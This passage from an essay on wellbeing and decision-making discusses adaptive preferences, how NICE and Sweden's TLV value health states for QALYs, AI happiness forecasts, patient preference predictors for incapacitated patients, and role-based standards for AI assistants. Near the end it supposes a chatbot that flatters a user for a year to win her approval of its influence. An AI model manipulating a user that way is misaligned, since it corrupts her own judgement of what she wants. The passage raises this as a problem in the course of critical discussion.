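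Disability scholars object when people apply this argument to disabled people. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that dismissing a disabled person's satisfaction as mere adaptation assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. People have long discounted what disabled people say about their own lives, and an AI that adjusted disabled people's ratings downwards would do the same automatically. It would also be inconsistent unless it were equally suspicious of other people's contentment, since a healthy office worker may have stopped wanting free evenings because he doesn't expect to get any.

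An AI therefore needs evidence about the particular case before it discounts a report. In Kerala and Bihar, life expectancy contradicted what people said about their health, but in the dialysis study, patients' momentary reports agreed with how they remembered the week. Elster's sign can help too. Some Deaf adults decline cochlear implants that they could have, so it's hard to explain their preference as an adjustment to something they can't get.

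Believing people who say their lives are good doesn't mean leaving unfair conditions alone. A town can believe a wheelchair user who says she is happy and still build a ramp to the library, because she has as much right to use the library as anyone else.

### Whose ratings health agencies use

Health agencies have had to choose an informant because they compare treatments for very different illnesses. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in perfect health counts as 1, and being dead counts as 0. If a treatment gives someone *t*ᵢ years in a state of health with value *u*ᵢ, then

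QALYs = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*t*ᵢ.

This is a version of the adding-up rule that uses ratings of whole states of health instead of ratings of moments. Unlike that rule, it usually discounts future years. At the 3% a year used in Sweden, a year of perfect health ten years from now counts as 0.74 of a year now.

NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, asks patients to describe their health and the public to value it. Its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains the method. Patients fill in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which asks how much trouble they have with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five possible answers to each question, so it can describe 3,125 states of health. A "value set" converts the answers into a single number. NICE's manuals require value sets to be based on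 choices between states of health made by a representative sample of the UK population.

One such method is the time trade-off. If someone finds ten years in a certain state of health as good as seven years in perfect health, the state gets a value of 0.7. The patient reports which problems she has, and the public decides how bad those problems are. The public can judge a state to be worse than death, which gives it a negative value. According to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, the worst state was valued at −0.59 in the old British ratings and −0.57 in the new ones.

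An invented example shows how much the choice of informant can matter. Suppose the public values life with an illness at 0.4 if untreated and 0.7 if treated, while patients value it at 0.7 and 0.85. One drug adds two years of life without relieving the illness. Another relieves the illness for four years without extending life. Each costs an extra £30,000, and the example ignores discounting.

| Drug | QALYs gained, public's ratings | Cost per QALY | QALYs gained, patients' ratings | Cost per QALY |
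|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two years of life | 0.8 | £37,500 | 1.4 | £21,429 |
| Relieves the illness for four years | 1.2 | £25,000 | 0.6 | £50,000 |

At NICE's current threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, only the second drug, which relieves symptoms, is good value by the public's ratings, and only the first, which extends life, is good value by the patients' ratings. Patients' higher ratings make extra years with the illness more valuable, but they also leave less room for a treatment to improve those years. Trusting patients who say they are doing well could therefore make it harder for them to get a drug that relieves their symptoms.

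NICE's data show a similar effect, even though both of its value sets come from the public. The new ratings are higher on average and closer together than the old ones, which date from the early 1990s. In a sample of 39 past decisions, switching to the new ratings lowered the cost per QALY of cancer drugs by a median of 12%, but raised it by a median of 59% for drugs that treat other conditions, such as migraine and eczema, without lengthening life. NICE recognised that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the British drug industry's trade body, reports that NICE still confirmed the change on 27 August 2026.

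NICE defends the new ratings by saying they more accurately reflect what society prefers today. More generally, supporters of public ratings argue that the public pays for the health service and that any member of it could fall ill. In 1996 an expert panel convened by the US Public Health Service argued that public ratings are also fairer, because people who don't know which illnesses they will get have no reason to favour one group of patients. Some supporters also think that patients shouldn't lose their claim to treatment because they have adapted to their illness.

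### Sweden's alternative

TLV, the agency that decides which medicines the Swedish state subsidises, has applied new rules since 1 October 2026. Its *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026) requires the values used to calculate QALYs to start from asking patients with the condition how they experience their quality of life. Patients can fill in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, or value their own health directly with a method such as the time trade-off.

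If a company uses a questionnaire, it must state which value set it used to convert the answers, but the rules don't prescribe one. A company could therefore ask Swedish patients about their health and convert their answers with the public's ratings, much as NICE does. The agency's 2003 advice was to prefer valuations by people who have the condition. TLV proposed repealing that advice in its 2025 consultation on the new rules, *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel*. In its optional application template, *Mall för hälsoekonomisk analys*, TLV asks companies to justify the value set they choose.

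Swedish researchers asked people in a large survey to value their own health at the time, and used the answers to produce value sets. Most problems lowered these values less than they lowered the British public's ratings of imagined health. Anxiety and depression lowered the Swedish values the most, whereas extreme pain lowered the old British ratings the most. People imagining an illness may find pain easier to picture than months of low mood.

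Paul Dolan and Daniel Kahneman argued in 2008 that agencies should measure how patients feel instead of what people prefer. Someone who trades years of life to avoid an imagined illness shows how much she wants to avoid it, which is called decision utility. Her answer is likely to reflect the shock of falling ill more than the ordinary days that follow. Their argument also applies to the Swedish time trade-off, even though that method asks people about their own health. A patient may refuse to give up a single year because she wants to see her children grow up, however bad she feels.

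The case for the public rests on taxpayers' good claim to decide how to divide shared money, including how much a year of life should count against relief from pain. That claim doesn't make them good judges of what dialysis is like, which is the concern of Dolan and Kahneman's case. An agency can respect both points by telling members of the public how patients feel before asking them for ratings. In a 2011 study by Helen McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, people gave higher values to life with rheumatoid arthritis after learning how patients adapt to it. An AI that helps to allocate public money could use the same approach. The public has no such claim over a private decision between two treatments, and its rating of 45 is only a forecast there.

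### When an accurate forecast isn't enough

If an AI could predict people's feelings better than anyone else, it might seem perverse to let a worse predictor decide. This is the best argument for giving the most accurate predictor the last word, and it works well for choices that involve little besides enjoyment, such as picking a film.

The case for following a forecast of happiness fails when people want something else more. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, many students expected to be happier following their interests but chose a practical career, often with their families in mind. A perfect forecast of happiness would only confirm what such a student already believes. An AI that acted on it would overrule her on the basis of only one of the things she cares about.

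More generally, the economist Robert Sugden criticizes the assumption that each person has true preferences hidden beneath her errors, which an expert can recover. Many proposals to steer people towards better choices rely on this assumption. In a 2016 paper, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden imagine a man called Joe who takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Better reasoning wouldn't tell Joe which he really prefers, because he hasn't made an error of reasoning. He just feels more like eating whatever he sees first. Sugden thinks economists should care about giving people opportunities to get what they want, even if what they want isn't consistent.

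The Joe example is convincing because little is at stake. An AI could forecast how Joe will feel an hour after the cake, and he might want to know. Sugden's view is also less convincing when a choice depends on a false belief, as with the amnesiac who keeps using the toaster that shocks him. More freedom to choose between toasters won't help him unless someone tells him about the shock.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who defend gentle steering, reply that someone has to arrange the food in the cafeteria, and every arrangement influences people. An AI adviser is in the same position, because it has to mention one option first and leave many others out. It could still make its influence easier to resist by telling the student that it ranked the jobs by expected happiness and offering to rank them again by income or distance from her parents.

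### Patients who can no longer decide

Some patients can't have the last word because they are unconscious or have severe dementia. The people who decide for them usually follow one of two standards. Under substituted judgement, they try to make the choice the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, they choose what seems best for the patient.

The two standards can conflict even when everyone agrees about how the patient feels and will feel. In 1993 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed happy nearly all the time. He asked what doctors should do if, while still competent, she had signed a statement refusing life-saving treatment once she had dementia. Dworkin thought they should follow it because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo now enjoyed her days and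 no longer had the concerns that led her to sign.

Patient preference predictors fall under the first standard. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp and colleagues answer critics of their proposal to train a language model on a patient's writing and records. They accept that nobody can fully check its predictions, since even a patient who recovers may have changed her views because of the illness. But relatives' guesses are equally hard to check, so Earp and colleagues want to test both on the same hypothetical questions. They also hope a prediction would relieve relatives, who often find these decisions very stressful.

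Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a predictor fails whatever the records contain. If they include what the patient said about treatments like this one, her family and doctors would do better to read her words, because training a model on her messages strips away who she was talking to, when she wrote them and whether she was joking. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns in the general population. It might predict that she would refuse life support because she ordered Chinese food and watched horror films, and similar people refuse it. Even if that prediction were right, it wouldn't be based on her values, and her family might not realise this if the answer sounded like her.

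She proposes a search tool that finds and quotes relevant passages, with their dates and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Her family and doctors would then weigh them.

The argument leaves out an important middle case. A woman may never have mentioned ventilators but have written dozens of messages over the years about giving up driving, hating hospital food and dreading dependence on her sons. No single message settles the question, but together they are evidence of her values, and a model might combine them better than an exhausted son could. Marchegiani's warning about empty records still holds, but a predictor could meet much of it by showing the passages behind each prediction and making no prediction when it finds none.

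*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that doctors respect a patient's autonomy more fully when they follow a statement she made deliberately than when they follow even a highly accurate prediction. Her statement is a decision, while a prediction, however accurate, is only evidence of what she would have decided. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that the model draft an advance statement for a person to correct and approve while she is still competent. Her approval would turn the model's prediction into her decision. She would still be forecasting a life she hasn't lived, so the draft should include reports from patients already in the condition it covers.

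The main objection in principle to preference predictors is that they rely on impersonal information. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look for a use that even critics could accept. They argue that predictors could improve the speed, accuracy and consistency of best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care. This seems right for a patient with no family and no records, because her doctors have to rely on what they know about other people anyway. But someone still has to choose whose views the predictor is trained on, because one trained on what healthy people want could present their bleak view of illness as her best interest.

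### Roles and written rules

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not give any set of preferences the last word. People's preferences change, conflict from one situation to another and sometimes can't be put on a single scale. Learning preferences can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade every consideration off against the others, but a general assistant needs a different target. They propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

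A personal adviser should normally leave the decision to its user, a hospital tool should give great weight to the patient's earlier decisions, and a system that allocates public money should answer to the public. But people disagree about what a good assistant does. Some would want it to argue with a user who plans to quit her job tonight, and others would find that intrusive.

An assistant can also change what its user wants. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on this influence, including that people should endorse the changes on reflection. But an AI that changes someone enough will also change what she endorses, which weakens this test. A chatbot that had flattered a user for a year might easily win her approval. It would help to ask her at the start what kinds of influence she would object to, and to check later changes against her answer.

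AI companies have already written standards of this kind, though without negotiating them with everyone affected. In the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says the model should generally "err on the side of their autonomy" when users want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI wants the assistant to push back politely on requests that run against users' interests, but to respect their final decision. Both companies let the model disagree with competent adults about what is good for them, but leave the decision to them.

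Anthropic uses a different standard for users who come to depend on the model. It accepts reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection". A programmer who asks for finished code may be happy never to learn to write it, while someone who turns to the model every night for comfort may wish she had more friends to call. How often a user returns doesn't show whether she would endorse her reliance, but she can say how she feels about it if asked.
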